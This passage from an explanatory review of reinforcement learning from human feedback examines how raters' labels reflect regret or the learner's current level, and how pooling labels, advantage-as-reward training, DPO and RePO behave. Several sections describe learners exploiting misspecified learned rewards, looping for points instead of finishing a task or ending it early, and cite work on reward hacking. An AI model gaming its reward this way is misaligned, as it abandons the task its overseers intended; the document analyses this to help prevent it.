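where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are sums over the steps of each segment. The algorithm adjusts π until this formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Suppose α is 1 and the current policy gives each of the two actions in the chosen segment a probability of 0.5. If it gives the actions in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the formula predicts the rater's choice with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. Making the chosen actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely improves the prediction.

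In 2023 tests on simulated robot-arm tasks, this method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, and it ran 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks.

Hejna and colleagues also note that the algorithm can learn from recordings of any policy, however poor. This requires raters to ignore how well the learner would have performed after each action. Cho and colleagues argue that the algorithm should account for that later performance, because otherwise it can treat a policy's weaknesses as bad luck. For example, if a weak policy gets poor results from a promising state where a good policy does well, an algorithm without information about which policy was acting may model the state itself as unpredictable.

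Their method, policy-labelled preference learning, records which policy produced each segment. It scores an action by Qπ(s, a) − V∗(s), where π is the policy that produced it. Cho and colleagues prove that this equals

α [log π∗(a | s) − D],

where D measures how far the recorded policy is expected to depart from the best one later on. If the recorded policy is the best one, D is zero and the score is the same as in contrastive preference learning. In practice, the algorithm estimates D from the next few steps of the recording. If it doesn't know the policy, it assumes one that would always have taken the recorded actions.

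Cho and colleagues tested policy-labelled learning on six simulated robot tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, policy-labelled learning succeeded in 66% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for contrastive preference learning and 58% for a method that first learned a reward model. The reward-model method still did best on three of the six tasks. In the same test with recordings from a single source, policy-labelled learning succeeded in 72% of attempts and contrastive preference learning in 51%, so most of its lead doesn't depend on mixing recordings from different policies.

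A program generated these labels from estimated regret, so the tests don't show whether people judge actions this way. The same first step also scores higher as the learner gets better at finishing the job, which is the opposite of how the dog trainers' feedback changed.

### Raters who allow for a clumsy learner

People may have good reason to consider what a learner can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater recommends it to a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge. The paper proposes replacing the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the rater believes the learner will follow.

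This can reverse a rater's choice as the learner improves. Suppose a safe first move always leads to 0 points, while a risky one leads to a fork where one turn wins 1 point and the other loses 1. An early learner takes the losing turn 70% of the time and a late learner takes it 10% of the time, so the risky move is worth −0.4 points on average for the early learner and +0.8 for the late one. The table shows how often a rater who sees only the first move should choose the risky one.

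| What the rater compares | Early learner | Late learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards so far | 50% | 50% |
| Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Advantage for the learner they expect | 40% | 69% |

The choice in the bottom row changes because the rater expects the learner to handle the fork better, not because the rater's standard has risen.

According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should hold whatever beliefs lead to the best policy after training on their labels. If the labels are unlimited and error-free, and the learner can play perfectly, raters should assume perfect play, as the regret model does. Otherwise, they should allow for the learner's limits.

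Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a rater's mistaken belief can harm the trained policy, assuming single-step comparisons, error-free choices and a learner that can store a separate action for every state. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points could lead to a loss of up to 20 points.

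They tested the theory with simulated raters on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs. Each learner took random actions a fixed share of the time, and the raters' beliefs about that share could be wrong. Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four learners. For the learner that acted randomly 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect play did better than raters with accurate beliefs, with average returns of 3.1 versus 1.5.

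On this grid, raters who assumed perfect play never lowered the learner's average return by more than about 1.1 points compared with raters who had accurate beliefs. When the learner could play perfectly, raters who expected it to be clumsy lowered its average return by 4.4 to 6.2 points.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs affect people's choices, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After excluding people who failed attention checks and making the groups equal in size, the researchers analysed responses from 46 people per group.

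People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). On the pairwise measure used for the Atari ratings, people who had seen the crash were more cautious in about 65% of pairs, similar to the contrast effects in the main Atari studies. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video.

This is the closest counterpart to the virtual-dog experiment for preference labels, because different beliefs about the learner led people to judge the same behaviour differently. The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, and a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. To check what people thought of the car itself, the researchers asked them which skills it needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the answers from people who had seen the crash as less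 positive about the car's safety, which suggests that the video lowered their opinion of it.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the learner's known limits and showing them its typical recent behaviour between rounds of training. Recent behaviour is only a rough guide to what raters should assume, because the learner may improve after training on their labels.

### What if raters don't know the best behaviour?

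The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, but developers often want AI to help with tasks that people can't do well themselves. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they designed the delivery game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. This suggests the model can tolerate some mistakes by raters, but three moves on a small grid are much easier to judge than expert work.

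Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a rater's false belief can mislead the algorithm. Suppose a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and the rater wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a path to the left edge. An algorithm that knows the real layout, and assumes the rater knows it too, may conclude that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

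Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which is the segment's rewards plus the rater's own forecast of what will follow:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ([G₁ + V(end₁)] − [G₂ + V(end₂)]).

The forecast V doesn't have to be correct, because the algorithm learns it separately from the reward. The algorithm can tell them apart because the forecast counts only at the end of a segment, while rewards count at every step. In chess, a rater may like a segment that ends with the capture of a queen because the capture makes a win likely. If another segment continues from that capture to a defeat, the forecast at the capture no longer counts, so the algorithm can learn that the rater cares about winning rather than capturing queens.

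Marklund and Van Roy prove that this approach recovers the rater's goals even if the rater misunderstands the environment. They assume that the rater's choices consistently reflect an imagined future in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. The approach also works if people ignore the future and compare only rewards, because their forecast is then zero. The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the same model of choice.

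The delivery data only partly support this model. It predicts that people ignore where a segment starts, but the fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between ignoring the start and making the full allowance for it that regret predicts. However, Knox's team calculated that weight using the true best values, not participants' own forecasts, so the result doesn't test the model directly.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that raters may not know the best policy. They assume that raters add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how well the policy on view would carry on. With discounting, the score for a segment of L steps is

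r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²rᴸ₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹Qπ(sᴸ, aᴸ),

plus a limited error in the rater's estimate of Q. This lies between the other two models. It counts rewards as partial return does, and it considers the future as regret does, but that future depends on the current learner instead of a perfect one. In the fork example, it gives the same 40% and 69% as the belief-based model.

SP3O uses these choices to train a policy without a reward model. Several raters compare each pair, and SP3O converts the split in their votes into a difference in score. For example, if 73% choose one segment, the difference is 1 point. SP3O then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. After a set number of updates, the improved policy produces new segments for raters to compare, so their forecasts stay based on the current learner.

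In simulated robot control and language-model fine-tuning, SP3O beat the competing methods in most tests, and its lead grew as tasks got longer. These results support the algorithm, but they don't show that people forecast the future the way the model assumes.

### Teaching raters what to compare

Developers could ask raters to follow the model instead of changing the model to fit raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They changed the information, training or question that people received, and compared each group with people who got no such guidance.

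| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each segment's score | 39–43 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Taught it in the van game, then tested people on a different game | 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Slight, not significant |

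Showing the scores was only a proof of concept, because developers don't normally know the true rewards. Training people is more realistic, but regret was hard to teach. When people moved to a game about steering a spaceship to Earth, those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those who had learned partial return.

They also had less room to change. In the spaceship game, untrained people already fitted the regret model better than specially trained people fitted the partial-return model. This helps answer the objection about raters' knowledge, because it suggests that people can lean towards regret by intuition even if they find it hard to calculate.

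The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Rewording it to ask which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, while asking which showed "better decision-making" barely changed their choices.

In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards and where the van ended up. Instead, the question moved their choices significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

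Getting people's preferences to match a preference model more closely didn't always produce a better learned reward. In the van game, training people to follow regret improved the learned reward, but training them to follow partial return made it worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the partial return model's identifiability problems. Developers who ask for regret-based labels also need an algorithm designed for them, because one designed for partial return may treat an advantage as a reward.

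The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments, because the main tests compared individual labels and each person gave about 50. Ten people could therefore supply some 500 labels that weren't independent. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to compare a segment with a learner's usual behaviour, so it is unknown whether instructions could make raters follow a learner's progress more closely, or stop them from following it.

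## What happens when an advantage is learned and then maximised as a reward?

Most RLHF algorithms fit a score to each step so that the totals predict raters' choices, then train a policy to maximise the total. Developers call this score a reward. But if raters were judging how good each decision was, the score is an advantage, and the policy maximises the wrong quantity.

Maximising a learned advantage as if it were a reward does surprisingly little harm when raters compare behaviour with the best possible, as long as the algorithm assigns the best action in each state a value of zero. But if raters compare behaviour with the learner's own changing behaviour, labels from different stages of training can combine to rank a worse action above the best one.

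### Why the best policy can survive

Knox and colleagues studied labels that reflect the optimal advantage. The robot that has to reach a goal gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, whether the step is good or bad. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. If the robot receives these advantages as its rewards, it will still head straight for the goal.

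In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of zero, and no action has more. The learner's total therefore can't exceed zero, and it equals zero if the learner always takes the best action. Any worse action makes the total negative, because later steps can't add anything positive. So the best policies for the advantage are the same as the best policies for the original reward. This holds for any discount factor, because a discounted sum of zeros is still zero.

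The mistaken reward is also easier to learn from. If every step earns −1, the robot has to reach the goal before it can tell good steps from bad ones, whereas rewards of 0 and −2 let it tell immediately. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding V(s′) − V(s) to an undiscounted reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any function V of the state. They recommended the value under the best policy as a particularly helpful choice of V. For the robot, this choice gives −1 + 1 = 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 − 1 = −2 for a step away, which are the optimal advantages.

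Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids, using advantages learned from 100,000 error-free labels. Q-learning was faster with these advantages as the reward than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantages. But the reinforcement learning was unnecessary, because a learner that chose the action with the highest learned advantage in each state did better than all the Q-learners.

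### How the zero point gets lost

Labels that compare segments of equal length can't determine where zero lies. If an algorithm adds 1.5 to the score of every step, both segments in a two-step comparison gain 3, so the predicted choice stays the same. But the robot then gets +1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. It gains 1 point every time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes.

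Subtracting a constant can make the robot choose ending the task quickly over reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is nine steps away and jumping into a nearby pit, which also ends the task, has an optimal advantage of −5. If the algorithm subtracts 1 from every step, the robot's total reward is −6 for jumping into the pit and −9 for walking to the goal, so it jumps.

Fixed-length tasks avoid this problem because every policy collects the constant the same number of times. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

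For other tasks, they recommend letting some segments run past the end of the task. After the robot reaches the goal, it waits there and scores 0 for each further step. A two-step segment that reaches the goal and then waits gains the unwanted constant once, while one in which the robot is still walking gains it twice. If neither segment contains a mistake, a rater who judges by regret has no preference, and only a constant of zero fits that label. The extra labels that fixed the partial-return model in the delivery game included pairs that ended at different times, so they probably helped for the same reason.

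Across 30 random grids, adding these waiting steps significantly improved the policies of learners that treated the advantage as a reward, except with the smallest training set of 300 labels. It made no noticeable difference to learners that just chose the highest advantage, because a constant doesn't change which action is highest. (The caption under the published graph swaps the two methods, but the paper's text is clear.)

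The waiting steps moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero. The remaining errors can still create loops with a positive total score. If there is even one, a reward-maximiser never finishes, which is right for some tasks and wrong for others. It always finishes if every loop has a negative total.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. Treating the advantage as a reward and choosing the action with the highest advantage gave different results in only 75 runs. In 73 of them, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. The researchers don't yet know what determines that sign, so a developer can't rely on it being the right one.

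Developers could correct the scores directly by subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there. In the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. But if raters were comparing sums of rewards, the correction would make the learner ignore the future, so Knox and colleagues advise against it. A developer who is sure that raters judge by regret doesn't need a reward anyway. In their slides, Knox and colleagues don't recommend using an advantage as a reward, but say it is "not as bad as we would have expected".

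A program generated all the labels in these tests, which used small grids where it could calculate regret precisely. Doing so is much harder in larger tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes regret-based labels in its theory, but its experiments use labels simulated from sums of rewards because computing regret was intractable.

People's choices also only partly fit the regret model. Suppose a reward model for the delivery game learns to score single moves from labels that follow the weights fitted to people's choices. Those weights make too little allowance for where a segment started. When the van is one move from a $50 delivery, moving away and back costs $2 but scores about +38, while making the delivery scores about +23 and ends the trip. A learner that maximised this score would keep moving away and back for ever. The labels people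 actually gave led to near-optimal driving even when the algorithm treated them as based on sums of rewards, so this isn't inevitable. But the proof doesn't rule it out, because it applies only to raters who judge purely by regret.

### Pooling labels from different stages

The problem is worse if raters report the advantage over the learner's current policy. In the three-action example, suppose a developer collects 100 scores for the early learner and 100 for the late one, then fits one reward model to all 200. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average score for each action.

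| Action | True reward | Early score | Late score | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.6 (90 labels) | Never tried | −0.6 |
| Middling | 6 | +5.4 (10 labels) | −3.6 (10 labels) | +0.9 |
| Best | 10 | Never tried | +0.4 (90 labels) | +0.4 |

The reward model ranks the middling action first, even though every score was correct when the rater gave it. A policy trained to maximise these averages would always choose the middling action and earn 6, less than the 9.6 the late learner was already earning on average.

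An action's pooled score is its true reward minus the average value of the learners that tried it. For the middling action, that average is 5.1, halfway between 0.6 and 9.6, so its score is 6 − 5.1 = 0.9. Only the late learner tried the best action, so its score is 10 − 9.6 = 0.4. The best action scores lower, even though its true reward is 4 points higher, because raters judged it against a baseline 4.5 points higher.

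Pooling does no harm if raters score every action equally often at each stage. All three actions would then lose the same 5.1 points, and their scores of −5.1, +0.9 and +4.9 would be in the right order. But learners tend to try poor actions early and good ones late, so raters judge the good ones by a stricter standard.

The ranking in this example is wrong whenever more than four-ninths of the middling action's labels come from the early stage. Collecting enough late labels would correct it. With three late labels for every early one, the middling action's average falls to −1.35.

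Human feedback might not reverse the order so easily, because people praise mastered behaviour more than the advantage would predict. On a scale from −1 to +1, trainers in the virtual-dog experiment gave the detour about +0.20 after bad walks and −0.22 after good ones, which averages to roughly zero. Trainers in the garden-path experiment still gave correct steps +0.43 after seven perfect days, so pooling scores like these would leave the correct step well ahead. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks, but it suggests that the risk is greatest with trainers who stop praising what the learner has mastered.

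### Restoring the order

Comparing actions only within a stage solves the problem in this example. The early scores put the middling action 6 points above the worst, and the late scores put the best action 4 points above the middling one. Together, these differences recover the true rewards of 0, 6 and 10, up to a constant. If the developer compared the middling action's early score of +5.4 with the best action's late score of +0.4, the Bradley–Terry model would predict a 99% preference for the middling action.

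This works because both learners tried the middling action, which links the two stages. If the late learner had stopped trying it completely, the developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the best action was better than the middling one. Someone would have to judge the two side by side.

Developers can also record the stage at which each label was given. The reward model then learns one score for each action and one adjustment for each stage. Scores of 0, 6 and 10 fit all the labels exactly if the adjustments are −0.6 for the early stage and −9.6 for the late one. Each adjustment is the negative of the learner's value at that stage.

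In longer tasks, the adjustment has to vary from state to state, and an action's value also depends on how well the learner acts afterwards. Cho and colleagues' policy-labelled preference learning deals with this by using the policy that produced each segment. They designed it to stop algorithms from mistaking a weak policy's poor results for randomness in the environment.

They also tested the algorithm when it had to guess the policy from the recorded actions. Performance dropped slightly when the recordings came from a single source, but much more when they came from a mixture of policies. This supports keeping a record of the policy, although a program generated the labels, and the method corrects for the learner's later mistakes, not for a rater's rising standard. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language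 models and argues that regret is still useful when the environment has no randomness. The pooling problem can also occur without randomness, because a moving baseline is enough to cause it.

### When praise tapers off

Advantages average to zero under the learner's own policy, so a developer who tracked average feedback would see no progress even as the learner's true average reward rose from 0.6 to 9.6.

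Praise for the best action also falls as the learner adopts it. If the learner otherwise chooses the middling action, the best action's advantage is +2 when the learner picks it half the time, +0.4 at 90% and +0.04 at 99%. A reward model that keeps updating on recent scores will give the best action less and less reward, although the action's quality hasn't changed. For a similar reason, TAMER's robot unlearned a behaviour after one mild reward.

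Real trainers may stop giving feedback. Arumugam and colleagues found that most early feedback to Deep COACH was criticism. The trainer later briefly gave more feedback to correct some forgetting, then gave almost none near the end because the agent was behaving correctly.

When a trainer gives no feedback, the effect depends on how the developer records the silence. Suppose a trainer gives +1 the first 20 times the learner takes the best action, then ignores the next 80. The same trainer gives +1 to a worse action three times out of ten. If silence counts as zero, the best action averages 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. If the developer discards silent steps, both average 1, so neither method ranks the best action first. COACH avoids this problem because silence leaves its policy unchanged.

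### Loops that pay

An agent that maximises human feedback can also get stuck in loops like those in the garden-path experiments. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) attribute these loops to trainers' tendency to give more praise than criticism.

They noticed that earlier researchers had usually avoided this by making learners short-sighted. Discount factors for human feedback were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER's was zero, whereas researchers rarely go below 0.9 for programmed rewards. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

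Knox and Stone also tried letting the task continue after the learner reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off future praise. This reduced the problem and solved it in some simple tasks, even for far-sighted learners. In anticipation of more complex tasks, they also tested an algorithm that updated states near the learner more often than distant ones, and the problem returned.

Waiting steps that score zero would not solve this problem. They help with comparisons because comparisons do not determine the zero point. When people give scores, they set the zero point themselves, so a learner that can collect praise before the goal and only zeros afterwards has an incentive not to finish.

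Exact advantages from a single stage of learning can't add up to a positive total around a loop unless the task's own rewards do, because the values cancel. If the advantages come from different stages, the total can be positive even when the task's own rewards don't make it so. Suppose a beginner wanders so much that being one square closer to the goal saves it five steps on average, while an expert saves only one. Both lose 1 point per step.

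| Source of the feedback | Step towards the goal | Step back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner stage | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Expert stage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Praise from the beginner stage, criticism from the expert stage | +4 | −2 | +2 |

A trainer could produce this mixture by praising correct steps at first and later responding only to mistakes. A learner that maximised the combined scores would gain 2 points every time it stepped forward and back, although it would lose 2 points under either stage's feedback alone.

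### A simulated trainer who gets stricter

Ramesh and colleagues simulated how falling feedback would affect agents learning four Atari games. They used a standard actor-critic algorithm and multiplied the game's own reward by a factor that depended on the agent's best score so far:

simulated feedback = L(best score so far) × game reward.

L started at 1 and fell towards 0, either linearly or exponentially, as the best score rose. The simulated trainer updated it at every new high score, every 2 million steps, or only once, halfway through the 10 million steps of training. In Pong, which also has penalties, the trainer gave larger penalties for bad play as the agent improved.

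The table shows average game scores over the last million steps.

| How L fell and when the trainer updated it | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Linear, once, halfway | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Linear, every 2 million steps | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Linear, at every new high score | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
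| Exponential, once, halfway | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Exponential, every 2 million steps | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Exponential, at every new high score | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The largest drop, about 98%, was in Breakout. All 12 exponential versions scored lower than the unchanged reward, but 7 of the 12 linear versions scored higher. In Beam Rider, two linear versions more than doubled the score. Either mild damping sometimes helps this algorithm, or its results vary a lot between runs. Ramesh and colleagues give no measure of that variation, so small differences in the table may mean little.

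The simulation tests something different from the pooled-label calculation. Except in Pong, L multiplies every reward at a given moment by the same number, so it doesn't change which action is best. The scores probably fell because the feedback became too weak or changed too quickly for the algorithm to learn from. The algorithm also learned from fresh feedback, so it never combined generous early labels with strict later ones.

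The simulated trainer was based on contrast effects, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't fit L to the ratings people gave in their video studies. They took the exponential fall partly from reports about Cobot, whose users may have given less feedback because they were bored. People in the video studies rated whole games, whereas the simulation changed the reward for each action. The simulated trainer was also strictest near the end of training, when the agent had set its highest scores, but the video study with a target from 80% of the way through training found no clear contrast effect.

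The simulated trainer also never became more lenient, because an agent's best score so far can't fall. If the agent suddenly got worse, the trainer's feedback stayed just as weak. Human viewers rated a middling game more highly after watching a poor one, so a real trainer might start praising a struggling agent again and help it recover.

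## Does the learner's level still affect labels for language models?

The learner's level mostly doesn't affect the kind of label that chatbot developers use most, in which a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. A higher standard counts equally against both answers, so the choice stays the same. The learner's level can still change a label if people rate one answer at a time, judge unfinished reasoning, or think about how a conversation will continue.

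People's standards for chatbots seem to have risen. Between 2023 and 2024, visitors to a public comparison site rejected both answers more and more often, though the models giving them hadn't changed. But throughout 2024, when visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before.

### Why a rising standard cancels out

Let y₁ and y₂ be two answers to a prompt x. In a single exchange, an answer's advantage is A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the average reward of the answers the model currently gives to that prompt. V(x) is the same whichever answer the rater is reading, so

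A(x, y₁) − A(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) − V(x)] − [r(x, y₂) − V(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

This is why the best answer in the three-action example beats the middling one by 10 − 6 = 4 at both stages, and 98% of raters should choose it.

Any other baseline, such as the best possible answer or one from a rival chatbot, also cancels if it is the same for both answers. So choices between two answers to one prompt can't reveal which baseline a rater uses, however many choices a developer collects.

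The rater's standard cancels out only if it shifts both scores by the same amount. If raters become half as sensitive to differences in quality, the gap of 4 acts like a gap of 2, and the share choosing the best answer falls from 98% to 88%.

### Where it stops cancelling

A thumbs-up or a star rating applies to a single answer, so the learner's level doesn't cancel out as it can when a user compares two answers. A user who gives a thumbs-up whenever the advantage is positive will approve of a middling answer early on and reject it later, once the model has improved. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), learn directly from "good" or "bad" labels on single answers.

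Comparing scores across prompts can also be misleading, even if the model never changes. Suppose its answers are usually worth 9 on an easy prompt and 2 on a hard one. An answer worth 8 to the easy prompt scores −1, even though it is better than an answer worth 5 to the hard prompt, which scores +3. Pooling scores from different versions of a model can reverse the order of answers to a single prompt, as it did with the middling and best actions.

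In a conversation, V(x) still cancels when both replies follow the same messages, but what comes next may not:

A(x, y₁) − A(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] + γ[V(x₁′) − V(x₂′)].

Here x₁′ and x₂′ are the two conversations after the user's next message, and their values depend on how well the model will continue them. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. A guess earns 5 points and ends the conversation. A clarifying question earns nothing at first but leads to an answer worth 3 points from a weak model or 9 from a strong one. Without discounting, a rater who reports the advantage should choose the clarifying question 12% of the time for the weak model and 98% of the time for the strong one.

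Labels for unfinished reasoning can also depend on the model's level, even without human raters. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* explains that developers often label a reasoning step automatically by having a model continue from it and checking how often the final answer is right. Suppose a weak model succeeds 10% of the time from a clever shortcut and 60% from a routine step, while a strong model succeeds 90% and 80% of the time. The routine step gets the better label when developers use the weak model, but the shortcut does when they use the strong one.

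Finally, raters may change their minds about what makes an answer good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. It found that people need criteria to grade language-model outputs, but also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen. If a rater notices several invented citations and starts checking for them, the rewards themselves change, and the rater may reverse an earlier choice between two answers. Because a model's typical faults change as it improves, its level could affect even side-by-side labels.

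### Does chatbot training already assume regret?

Knox and colleagues argue that chatbot developers have been using a regret model without realising it. Chatbot conversations have many turns, but the usual method trains the model to maximise each reply's score without counting later turns. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero.

The labels don't justify that choice. When raters compare single replies, the partial-return model learns the same reward for any γ, but changing γ can change which policy is best.

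If raters judge by regret, the choice of γ no longer matters. The learned score is then the optimal advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so the highest-scoring reply is the right one for any γ. In the clarifying-question example, suppose the strong model's 9 is the best possible result. A learner that maximises immediate reward will guess, because a guess scores 5 and a question scores 0. A learner that maximises the optimal advantage will ask, because the guess scores −4 and the question scores 0.

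The training algorithm is the same under either interpretation as long as each label compares single replies. If raters compare sequences of several replies, only the first reply counts under the partial-return model with γ = 0, while every reply counts under the regret model.

In a talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox hypothesizes that annotators judge by regret. The human evidence for this comes from the delivery game, not from chatbot raters. Raters may not think about the rest of a conversation at all. If they do, they may imagine it continuing with the chatbot they know rather than a perfect one, and then their labels would change as the chatbot improved.

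Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also be understood as learning an advantage. As well as fitting raters' choices, DPO keeps the policy fairly close to a reference model, usually the model before preference training. *A Regret Minimization Framework* derives a formula for the best policy under that constraint:

α log [π∗(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Q∗(x, y) − V∗(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model and α sets the penalty for deviating from it. The left-hand side measures how much more likely the best policy is than the reference model to give an answer. DPO learns this quantity from raters' choices, and the right-hand side shows that it is an optimal advantage.

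Suppose α is 4 and the reference model gives the middling and best answers half the time each. Then V∗ is 8.48, the two advantages are −2.48 and +1.52, and the best policy gives the best answer 73% of the time. The best answer's advantage is above zero because V∗ includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two advantages still differ by 4. The baseline V∗ also stays fixed during training, because it depends on the reference model and the best policy, not on the model's current behaviour.

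The same paper introduces regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), which adapts policy-labelled preference learning to text. It scores each step as

α [log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − D],

where D measures how far the model that wrote the text tends to depart from the best policy later on. RePO estimates D by comparing the probabilities that this model and the model in training give to the rest of the text. If the whole answer counts as one action, nothing follows it, so D is zero and RePO is the same as DPO. Any improvement must therefore come from treating an answer as a series of steps.

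The researchers tested RePO on two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates, as judged by another language model, and the other figures are percentages of maths problems solved.

| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| 1.7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
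| 4B, Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 4B, MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

Across five maths tests and both model sizes, RePO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons but beat KTO in only four. KTO's single-answer labels would be vulnerable to a rising standard, but these tests couldn't reveal this because the maths labels recorded only whether a solution was correct. The other preference data were synthetic, so the results show that RePO can train good models, but not that people judge text by regret.

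In another test, the researchers removed the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, but hardly changed its score with RePO. The researchers conclude that RePO already accounts for the uncertainty of an unfinished solution. However, in their main results DPO scored 77.3% on GSM8K without the extra pairs, so its true gain may be much smaller.

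### Stricter voters, the same ranking

The strongest evidence that people's standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same.

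They assume that each voter has a threshold, rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise chooses the better one. If two answers are worth 6 and 5, a voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the first and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the voters agree that the first is better. The table shows how votes on the same pair of models changed, in percentage points per month.

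| Vote | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes overall, and it rose in every pair.

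The evidence for a stable ranking is strongest for 2024. In the first months of the data, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points, then later settled 4 to 6 points below its starting level. A rising threshold also removes some comparisons from the count of wins. If those comparisons tend to be closer or more one-sided than the rest, the stronger model's share can change even when people compare answers the same way as before.

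A change in who was voting doesn't explain the stricter verdicts. The researchers tracked voters by network address, and among those seen over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month of difference.

The models in these pairs weren't improving, so voters' standards must have followed something else, perhaps AI in general. A developer's labels may therefore become outdated even if its own model hasn't changed. Seeing a stronger model in the previous comparison didn't make voters stricter in the next one, whereas in the Atari studies, watching one strong player lowered people's ratings of the next. Arena voters may already have had a settled idea of what chatbots can do.

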